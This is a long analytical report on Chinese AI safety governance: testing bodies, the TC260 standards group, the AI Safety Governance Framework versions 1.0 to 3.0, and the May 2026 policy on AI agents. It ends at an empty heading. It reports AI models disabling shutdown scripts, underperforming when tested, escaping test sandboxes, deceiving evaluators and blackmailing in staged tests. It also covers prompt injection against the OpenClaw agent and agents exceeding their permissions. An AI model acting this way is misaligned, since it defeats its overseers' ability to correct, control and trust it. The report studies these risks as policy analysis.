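The British and American institutes differ from CnAISDA mainly in their capacity. According to Singer and colleagues, both test models from companies in their countries, for example for abilities useful in biological or cyber attacks, and research how a developer could show that its AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The British institute started with £50 million a year and has had more than 100 full-time staff. In late 2025 CnAISDA had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese, so the Chinese scientists had failed to get a comparable team of testers. Singer and colleagues do not list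 the power to forbid a release among the functions of any of the three institutes.

### The bodies that test models

Of the testers, CAICT has the closest ties to a ministry. In April 2024 it launched a safety benchmark (a standard set of tests), and it recruits companies through an alliance that the industry ministry guides. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), companies register their models, CAICT runs the tests in June and July, and it then issues certificates and publishes results. In earlier rounds CAICT withheld the names of most models. Withholding names makes companies more willing to take part, but customers can't tell which product failed.

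In February 2026 CAICT greatly expanded the benchmark. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, the new version covers deception, loss of control, model self-awareness, misuse in dangerous fields, and the safety of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. CAICT's researchers had ranked loss of control fairly low three months earlier. They may have raised their estimate of the danger, or they may have just wanted a complete list. The tests CAICT runs will be better evidence of which explanation is right. Those it announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the list, and the results it published in 2025 dealt only with hallucinations (confident false statements) and coding models.

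Companies don't have to take these tests. In an interview summarised by ChinAI, the law professor Zhang Linghan said that China's regulation of the most advanced AI relies mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and timely reports to the government, and doesn't require regular red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. A developer with doubts about its model's safety could therefore skip CAICT's tests and keep those doubts private.

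The government may want something firmer. Chen (2026) reported in July, in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, that the authorities had started to build another benchmark for AI models. The report's examples of risks were data leaks and hallucinations, which are very different from what worries Yao.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory has more technical expertise because it trains large models itself. Its OpenCompass platform runs hundreds of standard tests on open and proprietary models. In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing severe risks. It sets red lines, and warning signs that come before them, for dangers such as strategic deception, self-replication and AI systems doing uncontrolled AI research. The two organizations then tested 18 models against the framework, partly with software from the British institute.

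In his part of *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Paul Triolo explains why this doesn't make the laboratory a national inspector. The laboratory builds models, takes government support, has commercial operations and would be judging its competitors. Triolo found little public evidence that it can require Alibaba, DeepSeek or anyone else to hand over a model before release, or that a bad result would automatically affect a regulator's decision.

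Two Beijing bodies also test models. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence has worked with Singapore on red-teaming. Zeng's safety institute has a benchmark called ForesightSafety Bench, which covers risks from autonomous agents and AI in science, including catastrophic and existential risks. Triolo sees a division of labour in which Shanghai builds the technical tools for testing and Beijing decides which risks matter. The division is probably less clear, since Zeng's institute has its own benchmark and the Shanghai laboratory has published its own red lines.

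The report's contributors also disagree about how much any of this affects developers. Triolo thinks that the Chinese discussion of safety has changed a great deal since 2025. Alvin Wang Graylin, who attended the same conference, heard from people close to the regulators that "safety" in practice still means security and control of information. He found that Chinese developers mostly treat safety as compliance and rarely make loss of control a priority. Both may be right, since the testing institutions have taken up the scientists' concerns while companies respond to what the rules require.

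### The standards working group

The body with the best chance of changing those requirements is a committee that writes standards. On 20 March 2026 TC260, the standards body under the CAC, announced a working group on AI safety called WG9. AI had previously shared a working group with quantum computing and other new technologies. WG9 first met on 31 March. Concordia AI lists its leaders:

| Post | Name | Institution | Link to government |
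|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | Zhou Bowen | Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed laboratory |
| Vice-chair | Zhang Zhen | CNCERT, the national cybersecurity emergency team | Has drafted TC260's Framework under the CAC's guidance |
| Vice-chair | Wei Kai | CAICT | Industry ministry |
| Vice-chair | Sheng Xiaobao | Third Research Institute | Ministry of Public Security |
| Vice-chair | Hou Yuanwei | China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center | Evaluates the security of information technology |

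This looks like a compromise between agencies. The CAC keeps the group inside its own standards committee, the industry ministry and the police each have a vice-chair, and the chair is a scientist whose laboratory belongs to none of them. This is inferred from the names, as there is no public account of how the agencies divided the posts.

People who disagree about safety can easily agree on Zhou. He calls for safety to keep pace with capability, which he calls the "45-degree law", and this lets him ask for more safety work without asking anyone to slow down. Huo of the NDRC had praised the idea at WAIC in 2025. WG9's five leaders include nobody from the NDRC, MOST or Tsinghua, but two of them, Zhou and Wei, come from the scientists' own network, as both are also listed as CnAISDA experts.

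At the first meeting Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to recognise each other's test results. The six priorities that TC260 published four days later were more ordinary:

- grading AI applications by their security risk
- assessing how mature security capabilities are
- chatbots that behave like people
- AI agents
- technical guardrails
- data protection

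Loss of control isn't named in the list, though the work on agents and guardrails could cover it. At the group's second plenary in May, more than 350 representatives of over 200 organisations discussed 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). A meeting that large gives companies many chances to soften a draft.

WG9 doesn't test models, but its standards could matter more than any one tester's results, because CAC filings are compulsory for chatbots while CAICT certificates are voluntary. If WG9 put a test for deception or self-replication into a standard that the CAC used for filings, companies would have to pass that test. The scientists would first have to reverse the decision to leave such risks out of the generative AI standard.

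### Who pays for safety research

The IDAIS scientists want one-third of AI research budgets to go to safety. China's progress toward that share can't be measured, because there seems to be no published total for state grants for alignment research or for safety research in general. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) points to the same lack of targeted figures. Most of the research groups are at universities, so the state presumably pays for much of the work through ordinary salaries and grants.

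Paper counts are a poor measure, but they show growth. Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier safety, meaning the safety of the most capable models, in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025.

AI safety work in China gets very little money from outside the state. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* concludes that independent work has "basically no money", and that this is a greater obstacle than any lack of concern. Forbes counts 539 billionaires in China, and one or two of them could finance the whole field. But the Charity Law of 2016 requires charities to register, accept government supervision and work under the party's leadership. It encourages private money for schools and hospitals much more than for organisations with their own political agenda. Graduates who worry about AI can compete for a few posts or an underfunded doctorate, join a company that sells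 safety services, or treat the subject as a hobby.

In February 2026 the British government announced that its Alignment Project fund had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and awarded the fund's first grants to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. China may be spending more than that through its universities and laboratories. But Chinese researchers have little chance of setting up an independent evaluator, like METR and Apollo Research in the West, without money from the state or from the companies whose models they would test.

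### Does the World AI Cooperation Organization replace the association?

In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation organisation. Two months later, Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that the new organisation would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance, while the CAC would continue to regulate AI domestically. The organisation still had no members or founding date at the time.

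On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). The founders include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, but no major Western democracy. The agreement lists AI safety among the organisation's aims, but China has so far mostly offered help with development. In his speech at the World AI Conference, Xi promised 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries, and cooperation centres with Southeast Asia and the African Union. In Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), Xi presents WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South.

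The prediction has not come true so far. CnAISDA held its evening workshop two days after the signing and, according to the report on that event, will continue to represent China to safety institutes around the world. The two bodies also do different jobs. An organisation of 29 states can't easily represent China at a technical meeting with the British or American institute, and neither Britain nor the United States has joined it.

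Geopolitechs was closer to the truth about political priorities. The foreign minister signed the WAICO agreement and Xi announced the organisation himself, while CnAISDA ran a closed workshop in the evening. WAICO also suits many governments' priorities. Graylin and colleagues report that, among more than 1,500 submissions to a UN dialogue on AI that July, most non-governmental groups ranked safety first, while governments ranked building their own AI capacity first. The scientists still have their channel to foreign experts, but China's leaders have put more of their prestige behind WAICO, which is mainly about access to AI.

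### The four questions

1. Did the proposal come from the scientists? To a large extent. The model was foreign, but Zeng was using the eventual name by September 2024, and Singer and colleagues credit the group around Yao, Xue and Fu with building the association. The founding text's reference to existential risk sounds like them too. France and India had announced their own counterparts a month earlier without discussing whether advanced AI might be hard to control.

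2. Was there a channel to the decision? Yes, and a better one than in most cases, since the founders included a former vice-minister and an adviser to the State Council. It is still unclear which agency gave its approval.

3. Which body gained, and which resisted? Tsinghua became the centre of the association, and the industry ministry got two of the eight members. The CAC has no member in it but lost nothing, because the association cannot regulate and WG9 sits inside the CAC's own standards committee. The groups that had hoped to become the national institute did not get the role to themselves. No agency is known to have opposed the association, which would have been more surprising if the founders had asked for the right to inspect models.

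4. What other cause could explain the result? Diplomacy could explain why China founded a counterpart at all, since it had missed the first meeting of the international network and the Paris summit was approaching. Singer and colleagues think that the government's support came mostly from its wish to take part in global discussions. Diplomacy explains less about who leads the association and why its founding text mentions existential risk. China could have sent a body interested only in standards and development, and CCID would have been an obvious candidate.

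## The AI Safety Governance Framework from 2024 to 2026

The AI Safety Governance Framework probably contains the fullest official Chinese account of how AI might escape human control. TC260 publishes a new version every September, during the CAC's national cybersecurity week. The first came out on 9 September 2024 (Xinhua, *China releases security governance framework concerning AI*, 2024), less than two months after the Central Committee called for oversight of AI safety. According to The Straits Times, that version was the first in which China included an explicit scenario of future AI escaping control. The Framework has no legal force, but each new version has described the danger as closer.

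### The passages on loss of control

| | 1.0 (September 2024) | 2.0 (September 2025) | 3.0 (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AI might do | In future, acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to seize control from humans | The same, after a sudden and unexpected "leap" in intelligence | AI already shows a self-accelerating trend of recursive self-improvement; models may deceive evaluators, hide abilities and refuse instructions |
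| Where the passage is | Last item under ethical risks | Among the risks to society as a whole | Preface, model risks and a box of reported cases |
| Principle on loss of control | None | "Trustworthy application and prevention of loss of control" | Same heading, now beginning with AI agents |

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) lists loss of control last among the risks, after discrimination and changing attitudes to work and childbirth. The framework offers few measures against it. The countermeasures for ethical risks are to filter training data and check outputs for discrimination, and to give AI in sensitive sectors good emergency controls. Another chapter proposes registering AI systems above a certain threshold of computing and reasoning capacity, which is more relevant, but it doesn't connect the proposal to loss of control.

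The "leap" in version 2.0, quoted in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), makes the scenario harder to manage because a sudden jump would give regulators little warning. It is also closer to the intelligence explosion in Gao Wen's 2021 paper. This time the drafters proposed a remedy. Sheehan and Singer found that version 2.0 includes "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations, and an appendix whose first principle is that humans keep the final decision at critical stages.

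The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) treats recursive self-improvement as a trend that has already begun. It calls for attention and vigilance over whether the speed and direction of the technology will exceed what people can foresee and control. It does not say what would happen if they did, though Gao and his co-authors had called the consequences "catastrophic".

Framework 3.0 also puts the danger in two categories. It now lists a model taking permissions and resources without authorisation, or deceiving its testers, as an ordinary model defect alongside hallucinations. It still classes AI breaking away from human control altogether as a risk to society that "may even" appear.

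The principle on loss of control has also changed. Hong Yanqing's commentary on version 2.0 explained it as protection against runaway risks to human survival. In version 3.0, the principle begins with agents whose behaviour gets out of control. Human survival now appears under the first principle, in a list of things that call for timely action when they are endangered. In version 1.0, that list included only national security, the public interest and individual rights. The warning is now more urgent but also concerns a more ordinary problem, which may make it more effective, because a company can do something about an agent that exceeds its permissions.

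Version 3.0 also repeats a promise the Framework had made a year earlier, to study consensus-based guidelines for catastrophic AI risks. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) quoted the same phrase from the Framework ten months before 3.0 came out.

### How the Framework is built

Every version classifies AI risks, pairs them with technical countermeasures and adds measures for governments, companies and others. Version 3.0 has three classes of risk.

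- Inherent risks (内生) come from models, algorithms, training data and computing facilities.
- Application risks arise when people misuse AI or when it fails in use. Agents, robots and AI-driven attacks on computer networks each have their own heading here.
- Secondary risks (衍生), which some translations call "derivative", affect society, the environment and ethics. Loss of control over AI as a whole belongs to this class.

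Version 2.0 added the third class, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* by SESEC, a European project that tracks Chinese standards. In the same revision, TC260 reorganised its safety guidelines by stage, from developing a model to using it, instead of by type of organisation.

Version 2.0 also introduced five risk levels: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The level depends on where people use the AI, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. The levels are meant to let regulators in health or finance adapt them to their own fields and set stricter requirements for higher levels.

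Two of these three factors measure use rather than ability, which is reasonable for a medical chatbot. But an extremely capable model that a laboratory hasn't released would presumably score low on both, and in Gao's scenario the trouble could start before anyone outside the laboratory uses the model.

### Following one risk through the text

The first box in version 3.0 describes three kinds of reported behaviour. Some models refused to stop when users told them to, and changed or disabled the shutdown script to continue a task. Some detected that they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or hid what they had done. Others broke out of isolated test environments into real outside systems to improve their scores.

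The shutdown case closely resembles an experiment described in CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告（2025年）*, an AI safety report from January 2026. Palisade Research, an American non-profit, had told OpenAI's o3 model explicitly to allow itself to be shut down. In 7 of 100 runs the model prevented the shutdown anyway. Under the Framework, a Chinese company that saw this in its own model would go through roughly these steps:

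1. Classify the behaviour. It is an inherent risk, under model safety, because the model departs from what its makers expected. If the model runs as an agent with access to tools, the agent risks apply too.

2. Grade the risk. The same model would get a higher grade running a power grid than summarising documents in one office.

3. Limit what the model can do. The circuit breaker from version 2.0 only works if the model can't reach it, and a script that the model can edit fails that condition. Version 3.0 has an appendix on agents that would help. *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* (2026), an article on the South Korean news site OhmyNews, compares its rules to personnel management. Every agent gets its own identity and only the permissions it needs, a human approves dangerous operations, and when the agent retires, its operator cancels its credentials and clears away any processes still running.

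4. Test whether the limits hold. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described three layers of checks in CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026): the company assesses itself, a third party verifies the result, and regulators make spot checks. A model that hides its abilities could fool all three. CAICT's report lists possible answers, such as test environments that keep a model guessing whether the situation is real, traps that look like routine tasks, and monitoring of a model's reasoning as well as its output.

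5. Assign responsibility. The company has the main duty and is supposed to build safety into every step from design to withdrawal. The government's part is to improve rules and standards and to strengthen monitoring.

The weak point is that the company could complete the first four steps, find that the limits don't hold and release the model anyway. Doing so would go against official advice, but the Framework itself provides no penalty.

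### Innovation comes first

Version 3.0 calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority" (第一要务) and, in the same sentence, makes preventing risks the starting point and ultimate goal of governance. Version 1.0 has the same two statements in the same order, so the declared priorities have not changed despite three years of stronger warnings. The first principle in 3.0 also recommends regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test new technology under supervision and officials tolerate some mistakes.

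Also under inherent risks, a few paragraphs after the deceptive models, the drafters warn that certain countries use technological monopolies and export controls to cut off supplies of chips, software, tools and services. They obviously mean the United States. This combination is even odder, because American export policy isn't a defect of AI technology as hallucination is, but *anquan* means both safety and security, so the two can go in one list. Version 1.0 made the same complaint and listed the same supplies except services.

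The OhmyNews article points out that 3.0 also covers ideological security, "cognitive warfare" and cultural diversity, and that its principles for trustworthy AI include respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides. It concludes that for the United States, AI risk means technology escaping humans, while for China it means technology escaping the order of state and society. That contrast is too simple, since the first box is about machines escaping human control. But reading only the passages on loss of control gives a distorted idea of the document.

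### Who writes it

The CAC guides the work, and bodies close to it do most of the organising. CNCERT, the national cybersecurity emergency team, coordinated version 2.0. For version 3.0, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's Data and Technology Support Center first among the participants. OhmyNews counts 26 participating research institutes, universities and companies.

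Scientists could contribute to version 2.0 through the laboratories and universities it acknowledges, but the acknowledgements don't show which people contributed or what they wrote. TC260's draft *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), a related guide to using AI safely, gives a better idea of who does this kind of work because it names about 50 main drafters. None of the five scientists best known for warning about extinction is among them. The organisations involved include two state banks, data centres under several ministries, Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and the Shanghai AI Innovation Center, which is closely tied to the Shanghai AI Laboratory. If the Framework's drafters are similar, scientific warnings reach it mainly through technical staff who have read them.

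The CAC also publishes commentaries by outside experts, which show how it wants people to read the text. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, called version 2.0 a "major leap" in the thinking behind AI governance. According to Jiang, Wang wrote that the aim had changed from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control, and that the new section on society brought humanity's long-term survival into the scope of AI safety. Hong went further, writing that the update had brought "existential risks" into policy considerations. Neither commentary proves that CAC officials share this concern, but the CAC published both on its official website when it could have chosen experts who didn't write about human survival.

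The experts who explained version 3.0 on state television a year later were more practical. Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's support centre, who also helped draft the guide, wanted regular professional testing for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak guardrails. Wen Yuheng, a law professor, talked mostly about agents. They don't mention extinction in their published remarks. These were short interviews for a general audience, so they may not reflect what the drafters discussed. They are, however, consistent with the shift towards agents in the text.

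### Where the wording came from

The Framework has a lot in common with the red lines that Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue and Zeng signed in Beijing in March 2024. Six months later, version 1.0 covered self-replication, power seeking and help with weapons of mass destruction. The Framework's proposal to register systems above a capability threshold was also in the Beijing statement. Version 3.0 added models that deceive evaluators and agents that launch cyberattacks on their own, so all five red lines now have a counterpart in the Framework. But the scientists said no AI system should do these things, whereas TC260 treats them as risks to manage.

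The overlap is good evidence that the drafters knew these ideas, but weaker evidence that they got them from the Chinese signatories. TC260 had raised the possibility of algorithmic "self-improvement" in a 2019 white paper. Self-awareness, which the drafters feared in both versions 1.0 and 2.0, isn't among the red lines. Bengio and colleagues had warned in May 2024 of an irreversible loss of control over autonomous AI, but their paper was international, and anyone at TC260 could have read it without talking to Yao or Xue.

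Version 3.0 also has a political source. MIRI quotes Xi asking in Shanghai for laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response, to strengthen the line of security and prevent abuse. The Framework's principle on loss of control repeats this sequence almost word for word and, like Xi's remarks, ends with keeping AI always under human control. The Framework also names the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Xi had just launched, as a platform for international work.

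The preface also very probably alludes to Xi's speech, in which he asked how people should get along with thinking machines. It refers to finding the right answers to four "questions of the times" (时代之问) about AI, without listing the questions or identifying who asked them. Drafters at a standards committee would hardly do this unless they expected officials to recognise the questions, and few speakers other than Xi can count on that. This is still an inference, and the matching principle is firmer evidence.

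Xi's speechwriters may well have taken some of his vocabulary from the Framework. TC260 was sorting risks into inherent and secondary ones in September 2025, ten months before Xi used the same two terms in Shanghai. The technical committee later copied Xi's sentence about controlling AI risk.

The boxes have a more mundane origin in test results and news. The drafters cite industry reports, and the experiments that CAICT describes are mostly American. Officials had also been following the incidents of 2026. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reports that on 1 September Wang Lihong of the CAC called for particular vigilance about frontier models that bypass sandboxes and attack real systems. Two weeks later, this behaviour was listed third in the first box.

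### Why CAICT ranks the danger lower

In November 2025, between versions 2.0 and 3.0 of the framework, CAICT rated loss of control over AGI a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely to happen soon. Its January 2026 report has a similar emphasis. According to the report, governance worldwide was turning from "macro" risks to those that arise as industry develops, and the aim was to release the technology's value while removing obstacles to its use. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report* lists the four authors' affiliations as CAICT, an AI industry alliance, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security.

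They knew the scientists' arguments. Besides the shutdown experiment, they reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had resorted to blackmail in up to 84% of runs of a staged test, and that some models behave better when they think someone is testing them. They also cited the IDAIS statements from Venice and Shanghai, and the October 2025 statement on superintelligence. Evidently they still thought that hallucinations deserved more immediate attention. CAICT's own tests also gave less attention to the scientists' concerns for a time. The first version of its safety benchmark included "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", but the results it published in 2025 left them out.

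The ranking and version 3.0 contradict each other less than they seem to. CAICT was ranking loss of control over AGI, which it believes doesn't exist yet, while the new principle in version 3.0 mainly concerns agents already in use. An official could accept both by treating misbehaving agents as an urgent risk and superintelligence as a distant one.

The preface to 3.0 is harder to reconcile with CAICT's view. If AI has started to speed up its own improvement, a judgement that a risk is unlikely in the near term can quickly become outdated. Gao's argument also counts against ranking risks by likelihood, because if a capable system can behave well until it is too strong to stop, the risk may still look unlikely when it is too late to take precautions. CAICT did recommend long-term monitoring, but that helps only if the warning signs are visible.

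The newsletter Geopolitechs is more sceptical. When version 2.0 came out, it argued that China's lively academic debate on AI governance seemed to have limited influence on policymaking, and that the CAC had stopped rushing out binding rules and was using TC260's yearly updates to keep its influence. That would explain why a new version appears every September whether or not scientists have said anything new, but not what the drafters put in it. If the CAC had only wanted to stay visible, it could have filled the document with deepfakes and data leaks. The sceptical view fits the scholars' drafts of an AI law better than it fits the framework, which laboratory researchers helped to write.

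### What a non-binding text changes

In a state television interview, reproduced in Chinese in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen said that the Framework is not mandatory but is a "ruler" that regulators can use to measure companies. A sensible company would therefore measure itself first. The English version, China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), is slightly weaker and says only that regulators "may follow" the guideline. Wen also expects customers to trust companies that comply. Neither incentive is strong when compliance is expensive and a competitor is about to release a better model, but Chinese AI companies depend on the CAC's goodwill for their filings, so they have reason to take its advice seriously.

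The Framework's bigger effect is on later standards. Sheehan and Singer compare it to the voluntary risk framework from NIST, the American standards agency, but expect China to turn its version into binding standards and other regulatory tools much faster. Ten days after version 2.0 appeared, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a national standard for classifying and grading AI risks. The guide with the 50 drafters followed in January 2026. Some of its contributors came from the health, education and transport authorities, whose staff would have to apply such grades. China has since published a standard on the identity of AI agents, according to OhmyNews, and has begun drafting a mandatory one on their safety.

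This process is selective. The labelling standards came quickly, probably because the CAC already wanted labels and any inspector can check whether a video has one. A requirement to prevent an AI from seeking power is much harder to turn into a test that a company can pass or fail, and the generative AI standard leaves such risks out. Agent safety has a better chance because an inspector can check permissions, logs and human approval.

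The Framework is also useful abroad. Sheehan and Singer thought version 2.0 was mainly for domestic readers, partly because the CAC released it during cybersecurity week rather than at the UN General Assembly a week later. The official English translation suggests that foreigners were at least a secondary audience. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry's Guo Jiakun cited version 3.0 the day after its release, when asked about American researchers' fears of extinction. Xi was expected in Washington for a summit later that month. The summit probably did not prompt the release, since both earlier versions also came out during cybersecurity week in September, but it gave the CAC a reason to want a text that would impress Americans.

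### The four questions

1. Did the wording come from the scientists? Some of the ideas probably did, above all in version 1.0, which followed the Beijing red lines by six months and shares several of their items. By version 3.0 the drafters were also borrowing from Xi and from reports of what models had done. Xinhua's notice of the release says that the Framework implements China's Global AI Governance Initiative and mentions no scientist.

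2. Was there a channel to the decision? There was one through the institutions that help with drafting, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory is the best example. Its researcher Wang Yingchun wrote one of the official commentaries, and its director has chaired TC260's working group on AI safety since March 2026. For the more famous scientists, who mostly work at Tsinghua and in the Academy of Sciences, no direct part in the text is on record.

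3. Which body gained, and which resisted? The CAC gained the most, because it could set the terms for discussing extreme risks without waiting for an AI law or persuading other ministries to sign. No agency is known to have opposed the text, and none had much reason to, since it costs nothing until someone turns it into a standard. CAICT's ranking suggests where the industry ministry might resist if the CAC proposed compulsory tests for loss of control.

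4. What other cause could explain the result? The incidents of 2026 and Xi's speech would probably have produced most of the new material on loss of control in version 3.0 even if Yao and Zeng had kept quiet. Version 1.0 is harder to explain that way. In September 2024 there had been no such incidents to cite, and the plenum's resolution had asked for oversight of AI safety without mentioning machines that copy themselves or seek power. The drafters had to get that scenario from somewhere. Foreign research and the Bletchley summit are possible sources, but so are the Chinese scientists who had presented their red lines to officials in Beijing that spring.

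## Binding rules for AI agents

Companies can ignore the Framework's advice on loss of control without breaking any law. China's first steps towards binding rules in this area concern AI agents. In 2026 the government issued a policy on agents, ordered the drafting of a mandatory safety standard for them, and put some duties on makers of phones with built-in agents. The standard isn't finished, and the duties already in place have little to do with AI escaping human control.

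### The lobster craze

OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that can operate a person's computer. Chinese users called running it "lobster farming", after its lobster mascot. *Why China's government worries about AI* (The Economist, 2026) describes hundreds of people, mostly pensioners and students, queuing outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen one March morning to install it. China soon had more users than any other country. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance encouraged the craze because they sell computing power, and agents need a lot of it. Then agents deleted some users' sensitive data and used up computing power that others had not realised they were paying for, and people were soon paying to have OpenClaw removed.

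Concordia AI traces the official warnings about OpenClaw to 5 February, when the industry ministry's vulnerability database published a notice about "relatively high security risks" in some versions. In mid-March, the emergency team CNCERT warned that hidden instructions on web pages could trick the agent into leaking data, that it could misread what its user wanted, and that some plugins were malicious. A week later, the Ministry of State Security (MSS) added in its "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" that OpenClaw could spread misinformation. Regulators also banned the software in banks and other sensitive sectors.

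Most of these warnings were about an ordinary cybersecurity problem, outsiders hijacking an agent, and the owner of a misbehaving OpenClaw could still uninstall it. But an agent that misreads an instruction and deletes files is also a small, familiar example of the scientists' worry that a system will act on its own and do something nobody asked for.

A national database recorded 111 more flaws between 14 and 28 April, according to Xinhua's *China accelerates AI agent governance amid emerging security risks*. By then, The Economist reported, the government had told a group of unnamed experts to propose safety standards and rules for how agents behave. China was already drafting a national standard on agent security, and 13 Chinese companies had signed safety commitments on agents in early February.

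### The May policy

On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issued "implementation opinions" on agents, which Geopolitechs translates in full in *China's first policy framework for AI agents*. The policy is meant to carry out the "AI+" plan, which aims for more than 70% of users to adopt agents and smart devices by 2027. It lists 19 uses for agents, and Geopolitechs notes that the sectors include medicine, energy, the courts and public security. The drafters therefore assumed that agents would soon be used nearly everywhere.

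Article 8 lists "loss of operational control" last among security risks, after data poisoning, privacy leaks, algorithm tampering and system vulnerabilities. The policy doesn't define the term. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official attributed "behavioral loss-of-control" to agents' high autonomy and extensive permissions, and listed it with privacy leaks and unauthorised actions. The CAC seems to have meant an agent that does things its operator didn't allow. The policy's security articles don't mention agents copying themselves or seeking power, although TC260 had included both in the Framework.

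Article 2 calls for tools that can detect when an agent breaks the rules, intervene, block it and recover from what it did. It does not assign this task to anyone, although NDTV, in a syndicated report, described it as a requirement for developers. The sentence is in a chapter on building up the industry's foundations, next to items on datasets and software components. The Chinese text in Sinocism's bilingual version also limits the tools to "non-compliant" behaviour (非合规行为), so hiding abilities from testers would count only if a rule forbade it.

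The word "recover" is also important because the policy is about mistakes that people can still correct. Loss of control, as Gao Wen or Zeng Yi describe it, is a disaster that nobody can undo. Starting with correctable mistakes is sensible, but they are the easier part of the problem.

Article 6 divides decisions into three kinds:

- those that only the user may make
- those that the agent may make once the user has authorised them
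- those that the agent may make by itself

Users keep the right to know what an agent decides on its own and the final say over those decisions, and an agent may not go beyond what its user authorised. The policy doesn't specify how to classify particular decisions. Geopolitechs suggests some that regulators will have to classify, such as making a payment, deleting a file, approving a loan or controlling industrial equipment. The final say is worth little if the user learns about a payment only after the money has gone. It also protects only the user, who might authorise an agent to do something dangerous to everyone else.

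The policy has little legal force of its own. It isn't a law, a State Council regulation or a ministry rule, and *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), Xinhua's official English announcement, calls it "guidelines". Its security chapter sets no fines. Under Article 11, the CAC and other regulators are to decide where companies may use agents in sensitive sectors, and to apply filing, testing and product recalls, but only in accordance with existing laws, regulations and standards. For entertainment and office work, the policy relies mainly on self-assessment by companies.

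China's older rules on algorithms, data protection and cybersecurity already apply to AI agents, as the law firm Reed Smith has warned multinational companies. A company whose agent leaks personal data can therefore get into serious legal trouble. But if its agent resisted being shut down and harmed nobody, it is hard to see which rule the company would have broken.

According to Geopolitechs, many Chinese experts think that scenarios of agents escaping control assume unlimited resources and permissions. They say that in practice people can limit an agent's computing power, credit and access, or switch it off. That is a good answer as long as the limits hold, but two months after the policy came out, some agents at OpenAI got past their limits.

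### The mandatory standard

TC260 had meanwhile been working out what rules for agents might contain. In spring 2026 it published a 90-page study, which AI Safety in China summarised in *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The study divides an agent's work into perception, planning, memory and action, and lists 11 threats across these stages, with countermeasures for each. Most are near-term problems such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools, and failures that spread from one system to another. But the countermeasures include limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene, so TC260 was apparently giving some thought to human control.

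The study proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next one to two years. The first is a general security framework for agents, and others cover testing, cooperation between agents, and grading agents by risk. At TC260's meetings that spring, participants also discussed a standard on the data that agents handle. According to SESEC's *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026), it would require humans to double-check, where necessary, when agents work in critical infrastructure or for state authorities, or carry out high-risk operations automatically.

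The big change came on 27 June, when the national standards administration, 国家标准委 (2026), ordered a mandatory standard called "Basic Security Requirements for Agent Applications". It is first in a list of 29 planned standards, ahead of heated tobacco, hedge trimmers and electric wheelchairs. The notice puts the CAC in charge and gives TC260 the technical work. It names three drafters:

- China Mobile, the state-owned telecoms operator
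- the China Electronics Standardization Institute, which belongs to the industry ministry
- CNCERT

The standard's contents are known only in outline. 人民邮电报, a telecoms industry newspaper, reported in July that the standard would cover agents offered to the public and turn broad safety "red lines" into technical requirements that testers can check. The standard would also give regulators a legal basis for supervision and for deciding which products may enter the market. The newspaper listed the risks as information leaks, permissions getting out of control, tool misuse, and agents departing from what their users intended. The last is close to what researchers call misalignment and is the hardest to test, because a tester has to know what the user intended.

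The drafters have 18 months, the longest period in the notice, so their deadline would be the end of December 2027. No draft for public comment seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The text could also be weakened before it is final, as the CAC's regulation on AI companions was. The December 2025 draft of that regulation required a human to take over in high-risk situations, such as when a user was thinking about suicide. The final version, from April 2026, requires only "necessary intervention measures" and contacting a guardian or emergency contact.

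### The Hugging Face incident

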